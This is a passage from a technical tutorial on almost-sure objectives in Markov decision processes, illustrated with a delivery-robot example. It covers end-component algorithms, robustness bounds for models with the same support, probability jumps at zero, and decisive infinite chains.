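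The Depot, the Corridor and the Dock form one strongly connected component, and the Pit forms another. "Rush" may lead out of the larger component, so the procedure deletes it there. The other three actions still connect the three places and cannot lead out, so the three places form a maximal end component. Its largest number is 2, so it is winning. The Pit is also a maximal end component, but its only number is 1 and deleting the Pit leaves nothing, so T consists of the Depot, the Corridor and the Dock. Step 4 deletes the Pit, which has no path to T, and then "rush", which may lead to the Pit. Nothing else changes. The robot can win from everywhere except the Pit, and the remaining actions give the policy "always push".

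Step 4 takes more work if the robot starts in a Yard outside the building, which it can leave by a road or a ramp. The road leads to the Depot, but the robot may get stuck in traffic and still be in the Yard one step later. The ramp also leads to the Depot, but with probability one in a million the robot slips onto a Ledge. From there it can only jump, and it lands in either the Depot or the Pit.

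The first round deletes the Pit, "rush" and "jump". The Ledge now has no path to T, so the second round deletes it and the ramp. The Yard remains because the road still leads to the Depot. Without the road, the third round would delete the Yard too, even though a robot on the ramp reaches the Depot with probability at least 0.999999.

Step 4 gives the right answer for both the remaining and the deleted states. When it stops, every remaining state has a path to T, and no remaining action can lead to a deleted state. The agent can therefore reach T with probability one by always taking the first action of a shortest path to T. From a deleted state, the agent either has no path to T or can reach T only by taking an action that may lead to a state deleted earlier. By induction over the rounds, every policy starting from a deleted state has a positive probability of never reaching T.

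The procedure uses supports, labels and an automaton, but no transition probabilities. Models with the same support give it the same input, so they have the same winning region. The procedure also produces the finite-memory policy we were missing, since the agent only has to remember the automaton's state. One such policy wins from every state in the region, and by the argument about induced chains, it does so in every model with the same support.

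### How long the computation takes

Papers on the running time usually represent an MDP as a graph in which the agent picks the next edge at some vertices and it is random at others. Let n be the number of vertices and m the number of edges. The basic method for finding the maximal end components may have to find strongly connected components about n times. Each time takes time proportional to m, so the method takes time of order nm in the worst case.

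*Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2021) lists the improvements on this, which are to m√m, to n², and, with a randomised algorithm, to an expected time of m up to logarithmic factors. The randomised algorithm appeared in *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019). It can be improved by at most logarithmic factors, because any algorithm has to read its input. Given the maximal end components, finding the states that can reach a target almost surely takes time proportional to m, according to *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018).

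Large models often do not fit in memory as a list of states, so verification programs use symbolic algorithms, which store sets of states as compact diagrams and operate on a whole set at a time, for instance by finding all its predecessors. These algorithms are measured by the number of such operations they need. For a model with n states, the basic method for finding maximal end components needs about n² operations. Chatterjee and colleagues reduced this in 2021 to n^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, while storing about √n sets at once. For a parity objective with d different numbers, earlier symbolic algorithms found the maximal end components about d times, while their algorithm does so only about log d times.

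For recurrence goals (Büchi objectives) such as GF Dock, a program can find the winning region without computing end components. It repeatedly deletes the states that have no path to the target, along with all states from which the agent cannot avoid a risk of entering a deleted state. The remaining states form the winning region. The classical version searches the whole graph after each deletion and takes about nm time, or n² symbolic steps. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* reduces these to m√m time and n√m symbolic steps by searching more selectively.

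A set of states can become cut off from the target only if one of them has lost an edge, so the new algorithm keeps a list of the states that have lost an edge since the last full search. If the list has more than √m entries, the algorithm searches the whole graph again. At least √m edges have disappeared since the previous full search, so there are at most √m full searches after the initial one. If the list is shorter, the algorithm starts a search from each state on it and advances all the searches at the same pace. The first search to finish without finding the target has found a set to delete. The total work up to that point is at most √m times the number of edges leaving the states in that set. Those edges are then deleted, so each edge is counted only once.

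Bansal and Singh cite an evaluation in which the basic method ran faster than symbolic algorithms with better worst-case bounds. Their algorithm, INTERLEAVE, has the same n² bound as the basic method but avoids some unnecessary work. To find a strongly connected component, it picks a state v and computes the set F of all states reachable from v. No path leads out of F, so an action that may enter F from outside cannot belong to an end component. INTERLEAVE deletes such actions immediately. For example, if it picks the Pit first, it deletes "rush" before it processes the delivery loop.

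Bansal and Singh tested this on 368 standard benchmarks with a limit of 240 seconds each. INTERLEAVE solved 19 more benchmarks than the basic method and was on average 3.81 times as fast on the 149 that both solved.

Some simple-looking questions are harder. Suppose the robot has k target rooms and we ask whether there is one that it can reach with probability one. This differs from asking whether it can almost surely reach at least one of them. If a coin toss sends the robot to the left or the right room, it certainly reaches one of the two, but it reaches neither with probability one. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2019), in *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds*, answer the single-room question in time km plus the time to find the maximal end components. They also show that, when k is comparable to m, an algorithm substantially faster than m² would refute a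 widely believed conjecture about the satisfiability problem. In graphs without chance, the single-room question can be answered in linear time.

All these bounds depend on the size of the product, and the automaton for a complicated LTL formula can be larger than the model. For systems with a scheduler, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis give a test that takes time doubly exponential in the size of the formula but only quadratic in the size of the system. They point out that programs tend to be large and specifications short, which is the favourable case for this test.

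### Planning with several candidates

To plan for several same-support models, we can choose any one of them, compute a finite-memory winning policy for it, and use that policy in all the others. We can even choose a model that nobody believes is accurate. The papers by Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues on near-linear and symbolic algorithms assume, without loss of generality, that all possible next states are equally likely. For our robot, this means setting p = ½ and ε = ½, although both engineers think ε is tiny.

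Nor do we need to decide how much to trust each candidate. Suppose we gave model i the weight wᵢ, with positive weights that add up to one. The average probability of success under a policy would be

w₁ Pr₁(φ) + w₂ Pr₂(φ) + … .

With positive weights, the weighted average of the probabilities Prᵢ(φ) is one exactly when every Prᵢ(φ) is one. If the policy has finite memory and the models have the same possible transitions, every Prᵢ(φ) is one whenever any of them is. Changing the weights therefore doesn't affect whether some policy satisfies φ with probability one in every model, or which finite-memory policies do.

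Raskin and Sankur mention a medical treatment that has to work for two populations of patients that doctors cannot tell apart. If a finite MDP can model the treatment and patient, and the same responses are possible in both populations, then a finite-memory plan that almost surely cures patients in one population also does so in the other. The share of patients who recover within a month can still differ between the populations.

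The exact probabilities matter again when we choose among winning policies. In *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) consider robots that must satisfy an LTL formula almost surely and also return to some place infinitely often, for example to upload data. Many policies typically do this, and Ding and colleagues look for one with the lowest average cost between returns.

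Suppose the Corridor also has a side door, and trying either door is harmless. Both engineers think the side door opens with probability 0.3, so getting through it takes 3.3 attempts on average. The engineer who puts p at 0.7 expects 1.4 attempts at the main door and prefers it. The one who puts p at 0.05 expects 20 and prefers the side door. Both policies satisfy GF Dock almost surely in both models, so the engineers can start the robot on either one and time the doors later to find out which is faster.

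When an action has several possible outcomes of unknown probability, people sometimes treat planning as a game against an opponent who picks the outcome, as Ding and colleagues describe. McIver and Morgan's warning about adversaries applies here, because the opponent could make every push fail. A planner using the game would therefore conclude that GF Dock is impossible, although "always push" achieves it almost surely in both engineers' models.

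### Logics without numbers

Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues argue that answers about probability zero or one are robust to modelling errors. The results above make this precise for finite models by showing that these answers do not change, however large the errors in the positive probabilities, as long as the same transitions remain possible.

Their paper builds two logics on this idea. The simpler one is QRCTL, short for Qualitative Randomized CTL. Its formulas describe states, and each temporal operator comes directly after a quantifier over policies and runs. For example, the following quantifiers say that the agent has a policy under which φ holds to some degree:

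| Formula | Under some policy, φ holds |
|---|---|
| ∃ᵃˡˡ φ | on every possible run |
| ∃¹ φ | with probability one |
| ∃^{>0} φ | with positive probability |
| ∃ˢᵒᵐᵉ φ | on at least one possible run |

Four matching quantifiers express "under every policy". The larger logic, QRCTL*, allows any LTL formula after a quantifier, so the almost-sure winning region of φ is the set of states where ∃¹ φ holds.

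For QRCTL there is a short algorithm that needs no automaton. Its main ingredient is an operation on two sets of states, Y and X:

Apre(Y, X) = the states with an action that cannot lead out of Y and may lead into X.

In a finite MDP, the states that satisfy ∃¹(q U r) are then

νY. μX. (r ∪ (q ∩ Apre(Y, X))).

The symbols μ and ν describe two nested loops. The inner loop starts with X empty and adds states until nothing changes. The outer loop starts with Y as the set of all states, replaces it with the result of the inner loop, and repeats until Y stops shrinking.

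For F Dock, q is true everywhere and r is Dock. The inner loop first adds the Dock, then the Corridor, then the Depot. It never adds the Pit, so Y shrinks to the other three places. On the next pass, "rush" is excluded because it may lead out of Y, but the Corridor still qualifies through "push". Y stays the same, so the algorithm stops. This is step 4 of the earlier procedure in another notation. Checking a QRCTL formula takes time at most proportional to the product of its length, the number of states and the number of possible transitions.

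For ∃ᵃˡˡ(F Dock), the algorithm instead looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all already in X. Only the Dock satisfies the formula, since from the Corridor a push may fail and a rush may end in the Pit. For safety goals such as G ¬Pit, ∃ᵃˡˡ and ∃¹ hold in the same states, because any violation occurs after finitely many steps and every possible finite path has positive probability.

The logics can also be used to compare systems. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues call two states qualitatively equivalent if they satisfy the same QRCTL formulas. One intended use is the design of randomised schedulers, which decide which program thread runs next. An implementation must run every thread infinitely often with probability one, but it need not choose threads with the exact probabilities in the specification.

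How hard this equivalence is to compute depends on whether actions and random outcomes happen in separate steps. If each state belongs either to the agent or to chance, a program can start with large groups of states and repeatedly split them by looking one step ahead. In MDPs like the robot's, where an action and a random outcome happen in the same step, no method that looks only one step ahead can work. The paper describes this as surprising because it is easy to translate one kind of MDP into the other by adding intermediate states.

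If we put two same-support models side by side as one large MDP, each state is qualitatively equivalent to its copy. Equivalent states can also come from models with different states. For example, if one engineer draws the Depot as a single state and another draws it as two identical rooms that the robot uses on alternate laps, the two Depots still satisfy the same formulas.

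## How satisfaction probabilities change with the numbers, and why they jump at zero

Same-support models agree on which goals an agent can achieve with probability one. If the best achievable probability is below one, it usually differs between the models. As long as the supports stay the same, a small enough change in the transition probabilities changes this best probability only a little. But if a change makes an impossible transition possible, or the reverse, the best probability can jump from zero to one or from one to zero, no matter how small the change is.

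### A bound for same-support models

Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, compares two same-support models by the ratios of their probabilities. Let 1+ρ be the largest factor by which a positive transition probability in either model exceeds the corresponding one in the other. For example, if ε is 0.1 in one model and 0.05 in the other, this factor is at least 2, so ρ is at least 1. For every parity objective and every starting state, the best probabilities V₁ and V₂ in the two models satisfy

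|V₁ − V₂| ≤ (1+ρ)^(2|S|) − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. For an LTL goal, |S| is the size of the product with the automaton. The product copies the model's transition probabilities, so ρ stays the same.

With four states and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 1.01⁸ − 1, or about 0.083. With the same ρ, the bound exceeds one once there are 35 states, which makes it useless because two probabilities never differ by more than one. With 1,000 states it is about 440 million. For the bound to be 0.083 with 1,000 states, the models would have to agree to within a factor of about 1.00004.

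The change is often much smaller than the bound. Suppose the robot's only task is to reach the Dock eventually, and it tosses a fair coin before each attempt to leave the Corridor to decide whether to push or rush. The same equation as in the earlier coin example gives a success probability of 1 − ε/(1+p). With p = 0.5, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.101 gives ρ = 0.01 and lowers this probability from 0.9333 to 0.9327, which is less than a hundredth of the change the bound permits.

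Still, large models can be more sensitive. Take a row of 101 states in which a run moves one step left or right until it reaches either end, where it stops. If both directions have probability 0.5, a run that starts in the middle stops at the left end with probability 0.5. Raising the probability of a left step to 0.51 raises this to 0.88. Chatterjee uses such rows to show that the bound has the right order of growth for small changes. In a row of 2n+1 states, raising the probability of a left step by a very small amount d adds about nd to the probability of stopping at the left end, while the bound is about 8nd.

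### Ratios of polynomials

The proof rests on a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell for the place where a Markov chain first leaves a set of states C. For every state in C, pick one possible next state and draw an arrow to it. If the arrows don't form a cycle, following them leads out of C from anywhere. Multiply the transition probabilities along all the arrows to get the weight of this choice. The probability that a run from s first leaves C at the state t is then

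(total weight of the cycle-free choices whose arrows lead from s to t) / (total weight of all cycle-free choices).

For the robot that tosses a coin, let C contain only the Corridor. The arrow can point to the Dock, with weight (p + 1 − ε)/2, or to the Pit, with weight ε/2. An arrow from the Corridor to itself would be a cycle, so it doesn't count. The formula gives

((p + 1 − ε)/2) / ((p + 1)/2) = 1 − ε/(1+p),

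which agrees with the answer above.

The numerator and the denominator are sums of products of transition probabilities, with no minus signs and at most |S| factors in each product. If each transition probability changes by a factor of at most 1+ρ, then each product changes by a factor of at most (1+ρ)^|S|, and so does the sum. This argument would fail with minus signs, because subtraction can turn a small relative change into a large one. For example, when x rises by about one percent, from 1.01 to 1.02, x − 1 doubles. The numerator and the denominator can change in opposite directions, so the fraction changes by a factor of at most (1+ρ)^(2|S|). Therefore V₁ ≤ (1+ρ)^(2|S|) V₂, and the bound follows because V₂ is at most one.

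For a Markov chain, this nearly completes the proof. If C is the set of states outside the bottom components of the product, the formula gives the probability of entering each accepting component. Chatterjee's proof is longer because the theorem also covers games in which two players move at the same time, such as the snowball fight. In that proof, the run stops in each state with a small probability and earns a reward of one if that state has an even number. The formula gives the probability of stopping in each state, so the same bound applies to the expected reward. The bound doesn't contain the stopping probabilities, so it still holds in the limit as they tend to zero. When they do so one state after another in a suitable order, the expected reward tends to the probability of the parity objective.

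For an MDP, an optimal memoryless policy on the first model's product can also be used in the second. Its probability of success falls by at most the bound, so V₂ is at least V₁ minus the bound. By the same argument with the models swapped, V₁ is at least V₂ minus the bound.

The ratio bound is stronger than the bound on the difference. If the policy is fixed, failure is also a parity objective, so the failure probabilities in the two models differ by a factor of at most (1+ρ)^(2|S|). If one is zero, so is the other, which again shows that the models agree on whether the policy succeeds with probability one. The ratio bound can also be useful when the bound on the difference is not. With 1,000 states and ρ = 0.01, a failure probability of 10⁻¹² in one model guarantees one below 0.0005 in the other.

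### From ratios to absolute errors

People usually state errors as differences, such as "each probability is correct to within 0.01". Let d be the largest difference between corresponding transition probabilities. Chatterjee's paper converts d into a ratio using the claim that ρ ≤ d/η, where η is the smallest positive transition probability in the first model.

This claim is false as stated. Suppose the smallest probability in the first model is 0.1, the corresponding probability in the second is 0.05, and no other difference is larger. Then d = 0.05 and d/η = 0.5, but the two probabilities differ by a factor of two, so ρ is 1. The proof covers how far a probability in the second model can exceed its counterpart in the first, and wrongly treats the opposite case as symmetric. In that case the smaller probability is in the second model and may be less than η.

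The repair is to use a lower bound that holds in both models. Let p_min be a positive number such that no positive transition probability in either model is smaller. If a and b are corresponding probabilities with a > b, then

a/b ≤ (b + d)/b ≤ 1 + d/p_min,

so ρ ≤ d/p_min. In the example this gives 0.05/0.05 = 1, which is correct. An appendix to the paper uses d/(η − d), which also works when d is less than η, since no probability in the second model can then be below η − d.

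The mistake doesn't affect one of the paper's most useful results, which is about carrying optimal policies from one model to another. An optimal policy for the first model may lose up to twice the bound on the difference when we use it in the second. Chatterjee shows that a deterministic memoryless policy that is optimal in the first model is within κ of optimal in the second if

d ≤ (η/2) · ((1 + κ/2)^(1/(2|S|)) − 1).

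When κ is at most one, this condition keeps every positive probability in the second model above η/2, and the factor of one half in front makes up for the difference between η and η/2. The requirement is strict even for small models. With four states, η = 0.1 and κ = 0.1, the transition probabilities must agree to within 0.0003.

### Slow runs magnify errors

An absolute error in a transition probability matters more when runs take a long time to succeed or fail. Suppose the robot has a weak motor and, at each step, leaves the Corridor for the Dock with probability 0.0005 and for the Pit with probability 0.0005. It eventually reaches the Dock with probability 0.5. If the probability of moving to the Dock falls to 0.0001 and that of moving to the Pit rises to 0.0009, each changes by only 0.0004, but the probability of eventually reaching the Dock falls to 0.1.

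*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes a theorem by Haesaert and colleagues that explains this. If two models differ by at most e in each step, the probability of reaching a goal differs by at most e times the expected number of steps until the run either reaches the goal or can no longer do so. For the weak motor, the bound is 0.0004 × 1,000 = 0.4, which equals the actual change. The theorem requires the models to agree on which states have no path to the goal.

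Waiting times can differ greatly between models with the same supports. A delivery takes 1/p pushes on average, so lowering p from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises the average from a thousand to a million, although "always push" still satisfies GF Dock with probability one. The average grows without limit as p tends to zero, so the supports alone don't bound the waiting time here.

A known p_min does give one. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026), the policy is fixed and reaches a target almost surely from every state. Let D be the greatest graph distance to the target, where the distance from a state is the length of the shortest path. By the earlier argument with blocks, the run misses the target throughout k blocks of D steps with probability at most (1 − p_min^D)^k. The expected waiting time is the sum, over all t ≥ 0, of the probability that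 the run needs more than t steps. Grouping the steps into blocks gives

expected time ≤ D · (1 + (1 − p_min^D) + (1 − p_min^D)² + …) = D / p_min^D.

When p is at most one half, pushing meets this bound exactly, with D = 1 and p_min = p.

The power of D accounts for the possibility that a failure undoes earlier progress. Suppose there are five doors in a row between the Corridor and the Dock, and each push succeeds with probability 0.1. If a failed push leaves the robot where it is, the robot needs 50 pushes on average. If a failed push sends it back to the first door, it needs five successes in a row, which takes 111,110 pushes on average. The bound is 500,000 in both cases because D and p_min are the same.

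Akshay and colleagues also computed expected waiting times for several test models. In two cyclic models that differ in their probability of moving forward, the longest expected time was 20 steps when this probability was 0.1 and 200 when it was 0.01. In a model with 100 states, one rare transition pushed the longest expected time above 10,000 steps.

### The jump at zero

Everything so far assumes that the models have the same supports, except for Haesaert's theorem, which requires only that they have the same hopeless states. If a transition has probability zero in just one model, the ratio between its two probabilities is infinite, so Chatterjee's bound is uninformative.

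A two-state chain shows that no other bound could take its place. In the first version, each state only returns to itself. In the second, the left state moves to the right state with a small positive probability and otherwise stays where it is, while the right state still only returns to itself. Starting from the left state, the probability of visiting the right state infinitely often is zero in the first version and one in the second. This difference remains one however close the two versions' transition probabilities are.

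This example is a simpler version of the robot's door. If p = 0, the door is jammed and a robot that always pushes never makes a delivery. If p is positive, the robot keeps making deliveries forever with probability one.

Rushing gives a jump in the other direction. "Always rush" satisfies GF Dock ∧ G ¬Pit with probability one when ε = 0, but with probability zero for every ε > 0, because the robot survives N laps with probability (1−ε)^N, which then tends to zero as N grows. If ε may be anywhere in an interval that includes zero, a guarantee therefore has to hold both at ε = 0 and for the positive values in the interval.

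The satisfaction probability can also jump by less than 1. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) contains a chain in which adding one transition, however unlikely, raises the probability of reaching a state from 0.5 to 1. Spork and colleagues give an example with three states whose behaviour differs by at most e in each step, yet for every positive e the states reach the goal with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1.

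The jumps arise from taking a limit. The probability of reaching the Dock within n steps is a sum of products of transition probabilities, so it varies continuously with them. As n grows, it never decreases, and its limit is the probability of ever reaching the Dock. The limit of an increasing sequence of continuous functions can jump, but at a jump its value can only be below the values nearby, not above all of them.

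*On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) states this property, called lower semi-continuity, for chains whose transition probabilities depend on parameters. Setting a parameter to zero can create sink states, which the run can't leave, and the probability of reaching the target may then drop. This probability drops from one to zero for reaching the Dock by pushing when p = 0, and for reaching the Pit by rushing when ε = 0. The probability of avoiding the Pit therefore jumps from zero to one at ε = 0.

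The same paper shows that there is no jump in chains whose only cycles are at the states where runs end. A robot that rushes once and then stops fails with probability ε, so its chance of failure falls smoothly to zero as ε does. A tiny ε leads to certain failure only if the robot keeps repeating the risk.

As long as the robot can also push, the probability of success under "always rush" jumps at ε = 0, but the best possible probability does not. If the door is jammed, the robot can only make deliveries by rushing, so the best possible probability jumps too, from one at ε = 0 to zero for every positive ε.

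Some programs compute a probability once as a formula in the unknown parameters and insert the numbers later. This can hide a jump. The probability that a pushing robot ever reaches the Dock is

p / (1 − (1−p)) = p/p = 1.

The simplified formula also gives 1 at p = 0, where the correct answer is 0 and the original fraction is 0/0. *Accelerating Parametric Probabilistic Verification* (2013) therefore allows only "graph preserving" parameter values, which leave the graph of possible transitions unchanged.

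Measures of how similar two systems are can also jump. Two states are probabilistically bisimilar if they have the same label and move to each group of equivalent states with the same probability. The probabilistic bisimilarity distance extends this yes-or-no notion to a number between zero and one, with zero for bisimilar states. Two identical copies of the left state in the two-state chain have distance zero, but if we give one of them a tiny chance of moving to the right state, the distance becomes one.

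This is a problem for models built from experimental data, whose probabilities are only approximate. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter notion of bisimilarity that rules out such jumps and gives an efficient algorithm for computing it. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi and Kiefer, 2026) proves that two states satisfy the stricter notion exactly when their distance stays small under every small enough change to the transition probabilities. It also extends the test to states whose distance is positive. Deciding whether the distance is continuous takes little more computation than finding the distance itself.

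### Finite horizons

A user who needs a thousand deliveries has little reason to worry about ε = 10⁻⁶. A robot that always rushes completes N laps without falling into the Pit with the following probabilities:

| Laps | ε = 0 | ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 0.00005 |
| for ever | 1 | 0 |

If a lap takes one minute, the robot finishes a thousand laps in less than a day and a million in just under two years. If it runs for only a week, its chance of falling is about one percent, so treating ε as zero is a reasonable approximation.

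Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a general result of this kind. If two chains differ by at most e in each step, the probability of any property that the first k steps determine differs by at most

1 − (1−e)^k ≤ ke.

They show that this bound is tight, so no smaller one holds for all such chains. The bound holds even when the supports differ. For the rushing robot, a thousand laps take 3,000 steps, so the bound is 0.003. The true difference is 0.001, because only one step in three carries a risk.

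As k grows, the bound tends to one for every positive e, so it is uninformative for goals such as GF Dock, which no finite number of steps can settle.

Bian and Abate also relate the difference between two chains to how well an observer can tell them apart. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ε is zero or 10⁻⁶, and an observer watches the robot rush for a thousand laps. The observer's best guess of ε is correct with probability 0.5005, barely better than chance. Rare transitions are therefore hard to find by sampling, even though they can determine what happens in the long run.

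### Which missing or extra transitions matter

A finite-memory policy that achieves a goal with probability one in one model may not do so in a second model with a few more or fewer transitions, depending on the goal. Under a fixed policy, both models are Markov chains, so we only need to compare their graphs. A state of either chain is winning if the goal has probability one from there, and losing otherwise.

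Removing edges can't break a safety goal that holds with probability one. If G ¬Pit has probability one, the run can't reach the Pit, and removing edges can't create a path to it. Each state must keep at least one outgoing edge so that the run can continue.

For the other goals, removing an edge can make success impossible. A robot that always pushes fails every delivery if the edge from the Corridor to the Dock disappears. Removing an edge does no harm if every state the run can visit before reaching the target still has a path to it. For example, if the Corridor also has a side door and the robot tries both doors in turn, it still gets out when one of them jams.

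Adding edges between winning states never harms a reachability goal such as F Dock. Until the run reaches the target, both old and new edges lead only to winning states, and every winning state keeps its old path to the target. The run therefore always has a path to the target, so by the block argument it reaches the target with probability one. The same reasoning works for recurrence goals, because the run stays among states from which it can reach the target again.

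A persistence goal, by contrast, can fall from probability one to zero when a new edge connects two winning states. Suppose a chain has two states, A and B, and the label a holds only in A. The run moves from B to A and then stays in A, so FG a has probability one from both states. If we add an edge from A back to B with probability one in a million, the two states become a single bottom component. The run then visits B infinitely often with probability one, so FG a has probability zero.

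The difference comes from the numbers in the parity objective. A new edge can enlarge one of the old bottom components by adding a state that was outside them all. For recurrence, no number is larger than the target's 2, so a component that contains a target state stays accepting when it grows. For persistence, states where the label fails have the number 3, and a single such state makes the component rejecting.

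| Goal | Removing edges | Adding edges between winning states | Adding an edge from a winning state to a losing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | never harms | never harms | harms |
| Reachability | can harm | never harms | harms if the run can use it before reaching the target |
| Recurrence | can harm | never harms | harms |
| Persistence | can harm | can harm | harms |

The last column assumes that the run can reach the new edge. For example, "Rush" with a positive ε adds an edge from the Corridor to the Pit.

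A planner who only cares about safety can therefore include every transition that any candidate model allows. This would be a mistake for deliveries. If the door is jammed in one model and only stiff in another, the planner would include the transition through the door and conclude that pushing always works eventually.

### Why small probabilities everywhere are no cure

One might try to avoid the jump at zero by giving every transition a tiny positive probability. All the models would then have the same support, so the same formulas would hold with probability one in each of them.

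Suppose that in each step, with probability one in a million, the robot ignores the model and moves to a location picked at random from all four. It can then get from any location to any other in a single step, so by the argument about bottom components, it visits every location infinitely often with probability one under any policy.

The models now give the same probabilities, but these are useless for comparing policies. G ¬Pit has probability zero under every policy, and so does any other safety goal that forbids at least one location. GF Dock has probability one under every policy, even if the robot starts in the Pit, because a random jump eventually takes it out. FG Corridor has probability zero under every policy. "Always push" and "always rush" get the same result for each of these goals, although one is harmless in the original model and the other ends in the Pit.

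In the long run, a robot that always pushes spends a quarter of its time in the Pit for any positive jump probability. It enters the Pit only through a random jump and needs another jump to get out. If jumps become a thousand times rarer, its visits to the Pit also become a thousand times rarer, but each one lasts a thousand times as long. Over a short period, the jumps have little effect. By Bian and Abate's bound, they change the probability of any property of the first 3,000 steps by at most 0.003.

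Smoothing works when people know the supports and apply it only to possible transitions. Suppose the robot has rushed ten times and never fallen. The observed frequency of falls is zero, and using it as the estimate of ε would remove the edge to the Pit. Laplace smoothing adds a small number, here one, to the count of each possible outcome, which makes the estimate 1/12. This is a poor estimate if the true value is one in a million, but the model has the correct support, so it gives the correct answer to every question about probability one. Smoothing can't settle the dispute with the third engineer, who thinks that a rush never fails, because whoever applies it must first decide whether a fall is possible.

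## Conditions beyond equal support

Two models with the same possible transitions can still differ in whether a policy satisfies a goal with probability one. The proofs for same-support models assume finitely many states, a policy with finite memory, transition probabilities that stay fixed, an agent that sees its state, and a goal that a finite automaton can check. Dropping any one of these assumptions allows a counterexample.

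### Infinitely many states

Suppose parcels pile up at the Depot while the robot works. At each step, either a new parcel arrives with probability u or the robot delivers one with probability 1−u. If no parcels are waiting, the next event is an arrival. The state is the number of waiting parcels, which has no upper limit.

If one parcel is waiting, what is the probability x that the number ever drops to zero? The next step either clears the backlog or raises it to two. In the second case, the number has to drop from two to one and then from one to zero, and each of these drops has probability x. Therefore

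x = (1−u) + u·x²,

which has the solutions x = 1 and x = (1−u)/u. The correct one is the smaller of the two. To see this, let xₙ be the probability of reaching zero within n steps. Then x₀ = 0 and xₙ₊₁ ≤ (1−u) + u·xₙ². If xₙ is at most equal to a solution, so is xₙ₊₁, so the sequence can never climb past the smaller solution.

For u ≤ 1/2, the robot clears the backlog with probability one. For u = 0.6, the probability is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 with one parcel waiting and (2/3)ⁿ with n parcels waiting. The models with u = 0.4 and u = 0.6 have the same supports, but the robot clears the backlog with probability one only when u = 0.4.

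Every state has a path to zero, and with u = 0.6 every possible transition has probability at least 0.4. The argument with blocks of steps still fails, because the shortest path from n to zero has n steps and probability 0.4ⁿ, which has no positive lower bound over all n.

Many infinite systems keep the property. In *Decisive Markov Chains*, Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr (2007) call a chain decisive for a target set F if a run almost surely reaches either F or a state from which F is unreachable. Every finite chain is decisive. In a decisive chain, the same graph conditions as in a finite chain determine whether a run almost surely reaches F and whether it almost surely visits F infinitely often. So two chains with the same support that are both decisive for F agree on both questions.

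A chain is decisive for every target F if it has a finite attractor, which is a finite set of states that the run reaches with probability one from every state. The run then returns to the attractor infinitely often. Because the attractor is finite, there is a positive minimum α among the probabilities of reaching F from those of its states that can reach F. As long as F stays reachable, each return gives the run another chance of at least α of reaching F.

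A chain is also decisive for F if there is a single α > 0 such that, from every state, the probability of reaching F is either zero or at least α. This holds with α = β^N if every possible transition has probability at least β > 0 and every state that can reach F can do so in at most N steps.

Abdulla and colleagues apply the first condition to programs that send messages over unreliable channels. A channel can hold any number of messages, and each message has the same chance of disappearing in each step. Fuller channels lose more messages, so the run keeps returning to a finite set of states. This argument works for every loss rate strictly between zero and one. In some older models, at most one message can disappear per step, and the argument works only if the loss probability is above one half.

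The parcel queue has the attractor {0} when u ≤ 1/2 but no finite attractor when u = 0.6. Two models with the same graph can therefore differ in whether they have a finite attractor, so we have to check each candidate.

The target also matters. The queue is a simple vector addition system, a finite program with counters that it can raise or lower by one. Abdulla and colleagues show that these systems are decisive for upward-closed targets, which are targets that the system never leaves by raising a counter. "At least ten parcels are waiting" is such a target, but "no parcels are waiting" is not. The queue reaches the first target with probability one for every u strictly between zero and one. *About Decisiveness of Dynamic Probabilistic Models* (2023) points out that these results rely on restrictions on the transition probabilities. Abdulla and colleagues give each transition a fixed weight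 that does not depend on the counters.

When the graph is infinite, there may be no algorithm to find the answer, even if the graph determines it. For vector addition systems, no algorithm can decide in general whether a run reaches an upward-closed target with probability one, but an algorithm can decide whether the run visits the target infinitely often with probability one.

Decisiveness also lets a program approximate probabilities below one. The program follows longer and longer paths, adding up the probability of those that have reached F and, separately, of those that can no longer reach it. In a decisive chain, the total of the two sums approaches one, so they confine the probability of reaching F to an interval as narrow as the user wants. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) describes this use. In the parcel queue with u = 0.6 and one parcel waiting, the first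 sum approaches 2/3 and the second stays at zero, so the interval never gets narrower than 1/3.

### Unbounded memory

A finite MDP also turns into an infinite chain if the policy's memory grows without limit. Suppose the Corridor has a gate that always lets the robot through to the Dock, and the robot carries a coin that lands tails with probability q. In round i, the robot tosses the coin

kᵢ = ⌈log₂(i+1)⌉

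times, where the brackets mean rounding up. It goes through the gate only if every toss lands tails. After a delivery it comes back and starts the next round.

The numbers of tosses are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and so on, with 2^(k−1) rounds of k tosses each. A round with k tosses leads to a delivery with probability qᵏ, so the probabilities of all the rounds add up to

½·(2q) + ½·(2q)² + ½·(2q)³ + … .

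This sum is finite if q < 1/2 and infinite otherwise. By the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then almost surely only finitely many of the events happen, and if the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then almost surely infinitely many happen. The rounds are independent, so this policy satisfies GF Dock with probability one when q = 1/2 and with probability zero when q = 1/4.

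Whether the robot almost surely makes even one delivery depends on q. With q = 1/2, it does. With q = 1/4, the sum is 1/2, so the probability that the robot ever makes a delivery is at most 1/2. The actual probability is about 0.42.

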